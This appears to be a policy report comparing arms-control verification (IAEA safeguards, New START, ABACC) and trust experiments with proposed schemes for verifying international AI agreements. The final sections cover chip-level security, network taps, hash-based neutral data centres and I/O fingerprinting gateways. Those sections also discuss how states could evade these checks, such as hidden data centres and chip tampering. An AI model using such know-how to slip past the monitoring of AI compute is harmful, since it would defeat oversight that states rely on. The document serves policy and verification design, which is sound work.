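In 1972, fifteen years before the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, a much broader ban with no inspectors. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but allows them to keep germs and toxins in types and quantities that peaceful work, such as making vaccines, can justify. Legal and illegal work can therefore use the same equipment and differ mainly in purpose. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security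 Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders thought they had little military use. It wrongly trusted that the Soviet Union had reached a similar view and so shared its goals. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government expanded its programme behind Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

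In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the story plausible. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The biologist Matthew Meselson then led a team that mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

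The lack of checks also made it harder for the honest party to show it was honest. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later emigrated, said he had assumed the Americans were running a secret programme too until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991.

Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to visit each other's biological facilities, but they never settled the terms of access to Russian military laboratories, and the visits lapsed. American officials still accuse Russia of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate. Its members spent more than six years negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations, visits and investigations, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets without catching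 cheats. Supporters of the protocol thought that imperfect visits would still deter some cheating.

### Safeguards on nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A government declares where its nuclear material is and how much it has. Inspectors then count containers, weigh and sample their contents, and install seals and cameras. Baker reports that the agency aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

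As far as Baker could establish, in about 50 years no state has tried to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under these comprehensive safeguards. States that wanted a bomb built other sites. Iraq ran a secret programme partly in buildings next to those inspectors visited, and came close to making a weapon. Outsiders learned how far it had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Inspectors had carefully checked the material Iraq declared, but had taken on faith that the declaration was complete.

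Baker's explanation for such a large gap should worry anyone designing an AI agreement. Negotiators around 1970 expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and report them. They thought most states could not build a separate fuel cycle anyway, and that no government would let inspectors go wherever they liked. By 1991 some of these assumptions had failed, but expanding the inspection system required new consent from each state.

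After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, states negotiated the Additional Protocol. A government that adopts it declares more sites and activities, and the IAEA can visit almost any location in the country, with some exceptions. Inspectors can wipe surfaces and test the cloth for particles of nuclear material. They still depend on national intelligence agencies to tell them where to look, and Baker considers this help irreplaceable. Many states have not adopted the protocol.

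The Additional Protocol of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a good but short record. In Iran, inspectors acting under the protocol found uranium particles at three undeclared sites, but limited cooperation kept them from learning exactly what had happened there. Even in cooperative countries, ruling out hidden nuclear work takes a long time. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was any in 60 of the 132 states that had the protocol in force.

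Inspections exposed a false declaration by North Korea but did not stop it from building a nuclear bomb. In 1992, soon after inspections began, the IAEA found that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared. The IAEA can report such a case to the Security Council, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalties and leaves the response to governments. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

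### Argentina and Brazil

In the 1970s and early 1980s, Argentina and Brazil were rivals under military rule. Both rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and worked on enriching uranium at plants that no international inspector visited. Whether either government had decided to build a bomb is still disputed, but each had reason to worry about the other.

Argentina and Brazil began with *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting capability or proving compliance. They signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, and in 1985, after both had returned to civilian government, their presidents issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy. Argentina's president invited his Brazilian counterpart to the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Brazil returned the invitation the next year. A presidential tour can't establish how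 much uranium a plant has produced, but these visits made it harder for officials on either side to claim that the other country would never allow access to its plants.

In 1991 Brazil and Argentina created a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. A separate agreement that year brought in the IAEA. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

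At each stage, goodwill between Argentina and Brazil seems to have grown slightly before checking did, and the checking then gave the next government less reason to reopen the question. But the two countries were also building a common market and bringing their armed forces under civilian control, so nobody can say how much the inspectors contributed. The arrangement still relies partly on faith, since both countries have long declined the Additional Protocol, and in 2004 Brazil screened its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors to protect the design. Neither country is known to have cheated, so ABACC, their joint inspection agency, has never faced a serious test.

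### New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged data on their forces, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). When inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, a soft cover hid the warheads' technical details. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage or short-range nuclear weapons.

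Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. According to The Republic, he said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies were openly seeking its defeat in Ukraine. He promised that Russia would still keep to the treaty's limits. Russia also stopped sending data, and the United States then did the same.

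The treaty's last three years thus tested whether limits could hold without inspectors or data exchange. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American officials, relying on national technical means, judged that Russia had not gone far above the limits but might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Satellites and other intelligence could apparently rule out a large build-up but not a small excess.

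New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving US and Russian strategic weapons without a treaty cap for the first time since 1972. Putin had offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Donald Trump called this a "good idea" but that his government never formally replied. Russia's foreign minister then said Russia would respect the limits as long as the United States did. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded every weapon to capacity, though it thought this highly unlikely.

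In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the statement (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). The following month, the Arms Control Association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found no negotiations under way in any format.

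### Do rivals need verification before they agree?

The table adds two agreements from Baker's study, SALT I and the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), which the United States and Russia signed with little or no cooperative checking.

| Agreement | Relations at signing | Agreed checks | Known or alleged serious cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Rivals, in a thaw | National technical means only | Accusations, none of massive cheating |
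| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Rivals, in a thaw | None | Large Soviet programme, exposed mainly by a defector |
| Comprehensive IAEA safeguards (from the early 1970s) | Varied | Declared nuclear sites | Iraq and others, exposed by war or intelligence |
| INF (1987) | Rivals, improving | Data, inspections, gate monitoring | Russian missile, alleged from US intelligence |
| ABACC (1991) | Former rivals, friendly | Mutual inspection of declared material | None known |
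| SORT (2002) | Fairly good | None of its own | None known |
| New START (2010) | Improving | Data and inspections | Possible small excess in 2024 |

Rivals have signed agreements that they could not verify, so it is not strictly true that they sign only what they can verify. But the unverified agreements required signatories to give up little that they wanted to keep. The United States had already given up biological weapons when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) once an earlier treaty's inspections had ended, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because a large arsenal was expensive to maintain. SORT's limits also applied for only one day. Baker quotes the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis, who dismissed the treaty as "domestic political theater".

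When the superpowers gave up weapons that they valued, they demanded more verification. *A Status Report on INF Inspections* reports that the Americans especially insisted on monitoring the factory gates. The need for verification seems to rise with what a state would lose if the other side cheated. The Soviet biological programme shows that a treaty states are willing to sign without verification may still be unsafe to rely on.

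### Does verification need political will first?

The Soviet Union refused inspectors in the SALT I talks because it feared espionage, but accepted them at Votkinsk fifteen years later. Better equipment doesn't explain most of the change, because by Baker's account, inspectors under the INF Treaty and its successors mostly counted things and measured their length. Some historians argue that "trust, but verify" has the relationship wrong, because Gorbachev accepted such intrusive inspections only after he had come to see Reagan as trustworthy. If they are right, verification could not fully replace trust in the other side's intentions, because some trust was needed before the inspections could begin.

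Technology still mattered, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative credits new ways of verifying missiles with widening the realistic options for arms control towards the end of the Cold War. The Votkinsk agreement, for example, would have been harder to reach without a way to see inside a sealed canister. Fear can also create the political will for verification, even when relations between states have not improved. States gave the IAEA wider powers because Iraq had frightened them.

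Monitoring from a distance requires much less consent than on-site inspection. The United States continued to watch Russian missile fields by satellite after Putin suspended New START. The global sensor network built to verify the nuclear test-ban treaty has detected all six North Korean tests, although the treaty has never entered into force. On-site inspection therefore depends on political will, but a state can learn a good deal without it when the banned activity can be detected from far away.

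### From missiles to chips

Baker, working as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, examined whether nuclear experience suggests that AI treaties are feasible. The study covers only rules on training models with very large numbers of specialised chips. Each chip would contain a mechanism for checking its use, such as a log that reveals tampering, and inspectors would confirm that the chips were where their owners said they were and that nobody had altered them. This resembles how the IAEA accounts for uranium and plutonium.

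Baker compares the burdens of AI verification with those states have accepted for nuclear verification. The superpowers disclosed the locations of their nuclear missile bases and let inspectors stand next to covered warheads. AI companies and governments might object to similar measures, such as disclosing where their data centres are or letting foreign inspectors stand near secret equipment. Baker's rough calculations put the direct cost of inspecting data centres at or below what states already pay for nuclear safeguards, for which the IAEA's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022. Baker concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than ones states have already overcome.

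Verifying an AI agreement would depend on demanding preparation. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing data or software, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early and be able to extend its powers later. Baker's advice to start small is based on the IAEA, which began with research reactors, moved on to all declared nuclear facilities, and gained strong powers to look for undeclared ones only after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program. An AI agreement would face the same division between *declared compute*, which a party has reported, and *undeclared compute*, which it has hidden or left out.

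*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more sceptical of the comparison. Nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. No equivalent measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm, and research on interpreting a model's internal workings has not produced evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that, without special tools, an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing. Legal and illegal stages at Votkinsk differed by 20 centimetres, whereas permitted and forbidden programs can run on identical chips.

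These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different promises. A limit on computing resembles a limit on missiles or plutonium, and Baker's comparison supports it reasonably well. A promise that a model will be safe, or that nobody will put it to a forbidden use, is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, where the same equipment can serve peaceful or military purposes. One of Baker's own examples, a rule to stop training when a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level, falls in between because inspectors would need both a count of chips and a test of the model that both sides trusted.

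The difference also affects how much political will an AI agreement would need. Satellites can find a large data centre, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that satellites and other unilateral methods reveal little about the computations inside. When Russia stopped cooperating with New START, the United States could still watch its missiles. If a state's partner stopped cooperating with an AI agreement, the state might have only images of the outside of a data centre and an estimate of its electricity supply.

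### How far the treaty record can be trusted

There are few arms control cases to learn from, and they are far from independent. Outside the nuclear field, Baker counts only two major agreements since the Second World War that required verification, one on chemical weapons and one on conventional forces in Europe. Many of the nuclear agreements involve the same two countries, so a single change of leadership in Moscow can affect several of them and be mistaken for several separate confirmations of a theory.

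Signed treaties are also not a random sample of the agreements that states might have wanted. Suppose that governments consider 20 possible limits, half of them easy to verify. They sign the ten easy ones, plus two others that no government much wants to break, and every party complies with all twelve. A historian who studied only those twelve would find that states complied with unverified treaties as fully as with verified ones. The data would omit the eight limits that failed for lack of verification, and omitting such cases makes verification look less important than it is.

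Selection effects can also make verification look more effective than it is. States tend to admit inspectors when relations are improving, which is also when they have less reason to cheat. Some of the good behaviour under the INF Treaty and ABACC may be due to the improved relations that made inspections possible. Baker's finding that the strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures needs similar caution. Some of those systems are strong because governments rebuilt them after earlier failures, and they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating since.

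Some successful cheating may also have gone unnoticed. Baker thinks few secret nuclear programmes have succeeded without the world learning of them, because a bomb deters enemies and brings prestige only if others know about it, although Israel and South Africa were slow to announce theirs. The Soviet biological weapons programme had no such reason for publicity and stayed largely hidden for more than fifteen years. A government that secretly trained a forbidden model for espionage would also have good reason to keep it hidden.

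## What experiments and surveys show about monitoring and trust

The friendships between inspectors at Votkinsk suggest that checking need not spoil a relationship, but we can't observe how relations would have developed without inspections. Experimenters can make that kind of comparison by controlling some people and not others. They have done this to study whether control makes people less cooperative. A large trial in India also tested whether auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them.

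### Does control make people less generous?

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired people as "principal" and "agent", roughly an employer and a worker. The agent's effort benefited the principal at the agent's expense. Before the agent chose how much to do, the principal could require a minimum or leave the choice free. In one version of the game, the agent started with 120 units of experimental money and decided how much to transfer to the principal, who received two units for every unit the agent gave up.

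Most agents transferred less when the principal imposed a minimum. A minimum should help the principal if agents are purely selfish, because such agents transfer only what the rules require. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they had taken the minimum as a signal of distrust.

An invented example shows how control can leave the principal worse off. Suppose the principal receives double what the agent gives and requires at least 10 units. A selfish agent who would have given nothing gives 10, so the principal gains 20. A generous agent who would have given 30 is offended and also gives only 10, so the principal loses 40. Control then benefits the principal on average only if selfish agents outnumber generous ones by more than two to one. If the minimum is 20 and both types give exactly that, control is beneficial when there is more than one selfish agent for every two generous ones.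 A mild requirement can therefore do worse than either a strict one or none, which fits Kosfeld and Falk's finding that the effect of control on the principal's payoff did not steadily rise or fall as the minimum increased.

Later experiments gave less consistent results. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, repeated the treatment with a medium-sized minimum and called their replication unsuccessful. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2025), in *Hidden costs of control*, reported four more repetitions that they had run. The researchers wrote that they "largely confirm" that hidden costs exist, but FORRT's catalogue of replications, in its entry *The Hidden Costs of Control*, dates that work to 2012 and classes the outcome as mixed.

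The hidden costs of control can be too small to affect the decision to use it. If the generous agent in the example cut the transfer from 30 to 25 instead of to 10, the mild requirement would be worth imposing whenever more than one agent in three was selfish. So the experiments give good reason to expect some resentment of control, but much weaker reason to expect that the resentment outweighs the benefits.

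Any hidden harm from controlling AI developers is most likely to appear in what they do beyond their obligations. A company might telephone a regulator about a worrying test result that it isn't required to report. Once the regulator imposes a detailed reporting form, the company may fill in the form and stop calling. That would be a loss, because the people who write the form cannot foresee every danger. But the principal in the game benefits from average effort, while a limit on dangerous training exists mainly to prevent the worst case. A regulator might reasonably accept less volunteered information from nine careful developers to constrain one that is not careful.

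### What happens when a binding contract ends

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied a different danger, that people protected by a binding agreement never learn whether they could have trusted each other without it. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes their 2002 experiment and illustrates the idea with two competing companies that agree to avoid a cheap but polluting manufacturing process. If they rely on each other's word and both comply, their chief executives come to trust each other, but if they sign a formal contract, each assumes that only the contract restrains the other.

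In the experiment, the first player received $8 and could keep it or pass it to the second player. Passing it on tripled it to $24, which the second player could split evenly or divide by keeping $20 and returning $4. They played four rounds. Some first players heard that their partner had opted for a binding contract, then heard after two rounds that the partner had rejected it. Others played all four rounds without contracts.

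With contracts in force, the first players passed on the money every time. After the partner rejected the contract, they did so only about 40% of the time. First players who had never had contracts began at about 86%, and their rate did not drop similarly in the third round.

The payoffs help explain the difference. A first player who cares only about money should pass on the $8 if the chance of an even split is at least 50%. Suppose half of all partners are fair and the other half would exploit the first player half the time. Without contracts, two even splits in a row raise the probability that the partner is fair from 50% to 80%. With contracts, everyone splits evenly, so the first player learns nothing about the partner, and the probability is still 50% when the contracts are removed.

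The fall may also have happened because the partner chose to give up the contract. A partner who has just refused to be bound may well be planning to keep the $20. As the magazine describes the game, the drop could reflect two rounds of missed learning, the refusal, or both. Experimenters could separate the two causes by withdrawing the contract themselves, so that players learned nothing about the partner from its removal.

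Both explanations matter for AI agreements. Russia's decision to stop admitting inspectors under New START resembled the partner's refusal, because the United States had to wonder what had changed. An AI agreement whose inspections expired on a fixed date would be closer to missed learning. Negotiators could reduce that problem by leaving some promises unchecked while inspections continue, so that each side builds a record of what the other does when it has a choice. They would have to choose promises whose breach would eventually be discovered and would not be disastrous.

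The two experiments also differ in who chose the constraint. Kosfeld and Falk's principals imposed a minimum on the agents, who often resented it. In the contract game, the person whose honesty was in doubt chose to be bound, and trust was complete while the contract lasted. This suggests that a developer who invites an auditor may create more goodwill than a regulator who sends one, although neither experiment tested that comparison. A rule that covers every developer may also cause less offence than one aimed at a single company.

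### Contracts between real companies

Companies commonly use contracts while also trying to build trust, and researchers disagree about how the two interact. *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (Lumineau, 2017) reviews the dispute, in which one camp argues that contracts crowd out motives related to trust. WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* reports that Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger used evidence from business to challenge the assumption that formal contracts displace trust.

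Robbins (2016) tries to combine the two positions. He argues that constraints increase trust, but only to the extent that people attribute the other party's good behaviour to the situation. A regulator could thus be confident that a closely inspected developer will comply while having no idea how it would behave without inspections, so this verification-based trust would last only as long as the inspections.

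In *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, Malhotra and Lumineau (2011) suggest that the wording of an agreement also matters. They studied 102 disputes between companies at different stages of a supply chain, all handled by one Western European law firm between 1991 and 2005. The files, more than 150,000 pages in total, included the contracts and the letters the companies exchanged during the dispute. The researchers distinguished control clauses, which guard against cheating, from coordination clauses, which set out who does what so that willing partners avoid confusion over their roles.

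They also coded the letters for trust in the other company's goodwill and trust in its competence, which roughly match the questions of intent and ability in AI policy. Control clauses were associated with less trust in goodwill but more trust in competence. Overall, companies with more control clauses in their contracts were less likely to continue working together. Coordination clauses were associated with more trust in competence and a greater likelihood of continuing.

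Malhotra and Lumineau take an example of coordination from earlier research on two technology companies. The customer was frustrated that its supplier took so long to make changes that looked minor. The next contract added a section explaining how the whole product fitted together, which showed both companies why late hardware changes caused delays. An AI agreement could similarly define what counts as a training run, which accidents to report and whom to call. Without such definitions, a rival might mistake a difference in bookkeeping for cheating.

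This is not strong evidence that control clauses destroy goodwill. Companies that already distrust a partner probably ask for more of them, so distrust may lead to the clauses as well as result from them. Every relationship in the sample came from a lawyer's files, so the sample leaves out contracts that prevented a dispute. The outcome measured was whether the companies wanted to keep doing business together, but a government may be content if a developer resents an inspection clause and obeys it.

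These results are even harder to apply to states. Students in a laboratory may resent control, but they have no missile designs or trained models for the other player to steal. The games therefore leave out what Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control, the damage that inspection can do to the inspected side's security. Individuals' reactions probably matter most among the people who run an agreement day to day, such as a company's engineers and visiting auditors, because they decide how much to say beyond what the rules require.

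### Who pays the checker?

Checks can also fail because the checker has reason to please the party being checked. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a remedy with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there had been required to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they chose and paid themselves.

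The audit system had strict rules. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, since plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

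The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" usually took place within a couple of weeks.
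- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the same colleges took readings at plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors tended to report readings just under the limit, which made a plant look compliant without looking suspiciously clean.

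| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (about a fifth of the typical spread between readings), according to a separate survey some six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They also faced the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for plants far above the limit.

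Some firms worked under both systems, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, and they reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the difference. The higher fee alone does not explain it either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the job properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than not doing it, while the average fee rose by only 21,000.

Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Max Bazerman and others that raises a psychological objection to reform, suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. New incentives in Gujarat nonetheless removed most of the false reports. But unconscious bias had less chance to affect those audits, because auditing a plant's emissions requires less judgement than auditing a company's accounts or an AI developer's safety case.

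Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not measure the effect of each one. They argue that the changes reinforce one another. Without back-checks, auditors on higher pay can still sell favourable reports. Back-checks do less if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still wins auditors business. A regulator that adopted only the central pool for AI audits could not count on the Gujarat result.

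Several conditions that helped in Gujarat may be missing in AI. A second team could measure the same chimney in the same way ten days later, but AI auditors do not always have an agreed test to repeat, and a developer may have changed the model in the meantime. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign at random and a regulator with a record of acting on violations. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. Two rival states have no common regulator with that power, but they can still prevent the inspected side from choosing its inspectors, as Argentina and Brazil did by checking each other's nuclear plants.

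Honest auditors also did not help with plants that submitted no audit. In each of the two years, about 30% of plants under the new system filed nothing, about the same share as before the experiment. Iraq's undeclared sites left a similar gap in nuclear safeguards.

### What polls can measure

Opinion surveys can show whether the public would support an agreement, but distrust of the other side is a separate question from support for a limit. Most American respondents in the Cold War survey distrusted the Soviet Union, for example, but that does not show how many of them would have accepted the INF Treaty with inspectors at the factory gates, or rejected it without them.

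A survey experiment can measure how much public support for an AI agreement depends on verification rather than trust. Pollsters would describe the same limit on AI training to everyone, but tell a random half that inspectors would check compliance and the other half that each country would rely on the other's promise. If 70% supported the first version and 45% the second (invented figures), verification would add 25 percentage points of support. If the survey asked only about "a treaty on AI", respondents would have to imagine the checks, and American and Chinese respondents might imagine different ones.

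Survey questions about whether companies can police themselves need similar care. Someone who answers "no" may think that executives are greedy, that engineers cannot control what they build, or that companies hide their accidents. These reasons call for different remedies, and better accident reporting would do little to reassure a person who doubts the engineers. Polls are most useful for judging what a legislature could pass, since most respondents have no way of knowing whether a proposed inspection would catch a hidden training run.

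## What engineering studies say states could check about each other's AI

Since 2025, several groups have tried to work out in detail, as an engineering problem, whether inspectors would catch a hidden training run. Much of the equipment they describe does not exist yet, so their answers are informed estimates.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists four checks that states could make on each other's compute. Three concern data centres that a state has declared: whether its account of the work there is accurate, whether that work obeys the rules, and whether the account leaves anything out. The fourth is a search for undeclared data centres. Most of the team worked at RAND, an American think tank, and they adapted their scheme from one that the IAEA uses. They interviewed 18 specialists, but released the result as a working paper, before formal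 peer review.

All four checks matter because a state that wants to cheat will target the weakest one. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation at a declared site but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden site. A careful government would cheat at a hidden site, and better equipment at the declared sites would not raise its 20% chance of being caught.

### One rule, from declaration to finding

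Suppose two states agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the scheme Baker and colleagues propose, each government would require companies with large numbers of AI chips to declare which chips they own and what they have used them for. The scheme covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, so universities and small firms would mostly fall outside it. The declarations about use would include trained models, training data and code. These are a developer's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would not read them directly. Computers that both sides had secured would process them and release only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail".

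Suppose a developer with 20,000 chips declares one training run of 7 × 10²⁵ operations over six months, plus 10²⁵ operations used to answer customers (all these figures are invented). The inspecting side picks random segments of the run, repeats them on a secured computer and checks whether the results match. It then compares the declared total with what the site could have done. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and training usually achieves about 40% of that, the site could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in six months. That leaves about 4 × 10²⁵ operations unexplained. If the developer used them to train the same model, the run broke the limit.

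The chips may simply have been idle, and power readings could support that explanation. Many findings will be similarly ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips in question and partial penalties. Inspectors would also have to work out whether to blame the developer, the company that rented it the chips, or the government. A government that reports a breach before foreign inspectors find it probably did not order it.

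Even a perfect check would show only that the training run stayed under 10²⁶ operations. Baker and colleagues treat whether such a limit prevents harm as a separate, unsolved problem.

### Six ways to check on declared chips

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three technical and three that depend on people. Any one layer, if complete, could in principle perform all four checks, so using several would protect an agreement if one failed.

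Security features inside the AI chips could give inspectors the most detail. With *secure boot*, a chip runs only approved basic software, and that software could keep signed records of the code and data used to make each model. Confidential computing, the technique in the British pilot described earlier, could let inspectors test a model without seeing it. But a chip's owner has physical access to it and could try to tamper with it. Manufacturers designed these features for commercial use, and security researchers have repeatedly defeated similar ones. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such technologies made by Intel and its rival AMD. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

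Two other layers use separate devices attached to existing chips. Network taps would copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors could compare it with what the declared work should produce. Analog sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use and temperature to show whether the chips had done more work than their owner reported. Since each device does only one job, its designers can favour security over speed.

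The host might suspect that such a device contains a spying function, so Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design, and that the host scan the devices, take some apart and restrict what they can transmit. The devices would also need sealed cases and random examinations, because inspectors might suspect the host of tampering.

Analysing the collected data requires a small "trusted cluster" of computers. The inspecting side would supply and guard the machines, while the host would control the surrounding room and everything that left it. This would reverse the roles at Votkinsk, where inspectors monitored what left the host's missile plant.

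The remaining layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They need little or no new technology and can help with every check, including the search for hidden sites. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could expose secrets, slow useful research and concentrate power in whoever runs it. Some proposed chips would refuse to work without a valid licence, so they could be used to control AI as well as to check it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of that control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects countries that import chips to resist remote shutdown anyway, because it would give the few countries that produce them, above all the United States, power over everyone else's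 infrastructure.

### Oxford's neutral data centre

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative combines several of these tools in one scheme built around *hashes*, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. By handing over a hash, a developer can therefore commit itself to a particular record without revealing it.

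The scheme works in four steps:

1. Equipment in the developer's data centre calculates hashes of the data, code and models that the chips use, and the inspecting side receives the hashes.
2. The developer later sends the underlying records to a neutral data centre that both sides helped to build, inspected and now guard.
3. Computers there recalculate the hashes to confirm that the records are the originals, then test whether the work complied with the rules.
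4. Only the results leave the building.

The inspecting side can keep its tests secret so developers cannot prepare models to pass them. But developers then have to worry about what a secret test might extract. Limiting a test's output to a word or two partly resolves this trade-off between transparency and security, because little information can leak that way.

The first step could rely on the confidential computing features that some AI chips already have, or on new hardware in the data centre's network that calculates hashes of all traffic. States could also use both, so that a flaw in the chips alone would not defeat the system.

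The Initiative deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. It assumed that developers will be able to train large models across several small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms will quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do. It also assumed that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover. A scheme that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions, if someone can build it.

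### A fingerprint of everything that enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, has since given a more concrete design for the network version. A gateway would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash the content passing through and send the hashes to the inspectors, who could later demand the matching records for replay at a secure facility.

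Developers and inspectors would each supply some of the gateway's components and check the other's, so they would not have to agree on a processor that both trust. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light between two fibres, would give developers a copy of everything sent to inspectors, so developers could confirm that inspectors received only hashes.

The gateway would also remove ways for either side to hide a signal. It would overwrite technical labels that a sender could otherwise choose freely, and release messages on a fixed schedule. Overwriting the labels would require random numbers that neither side controls, so each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway would combine the two.

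Inspectors would not need to replay everything. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and they check *k* records at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*.

If one record in a thousand is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding a false one, whether the data centre produced a million records that year or a trillion.

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the cost of keeping the records but did not measure it. They considered 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens (fragments of text) per second, which at 200 bytes per token comes to about 1,260 petabytes a year. Storing that on 28-terabyte hard drives at €500 each would cost roughly €22.5 million, which they put at under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. They deliberately chose a wasteful storage format, so the true figure could be far lower. However, the estimate covers only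 the drives, not the gateways, the replay facility or the inspectors. Nobody has built the gateway yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration would take a small team of engineers a few months.

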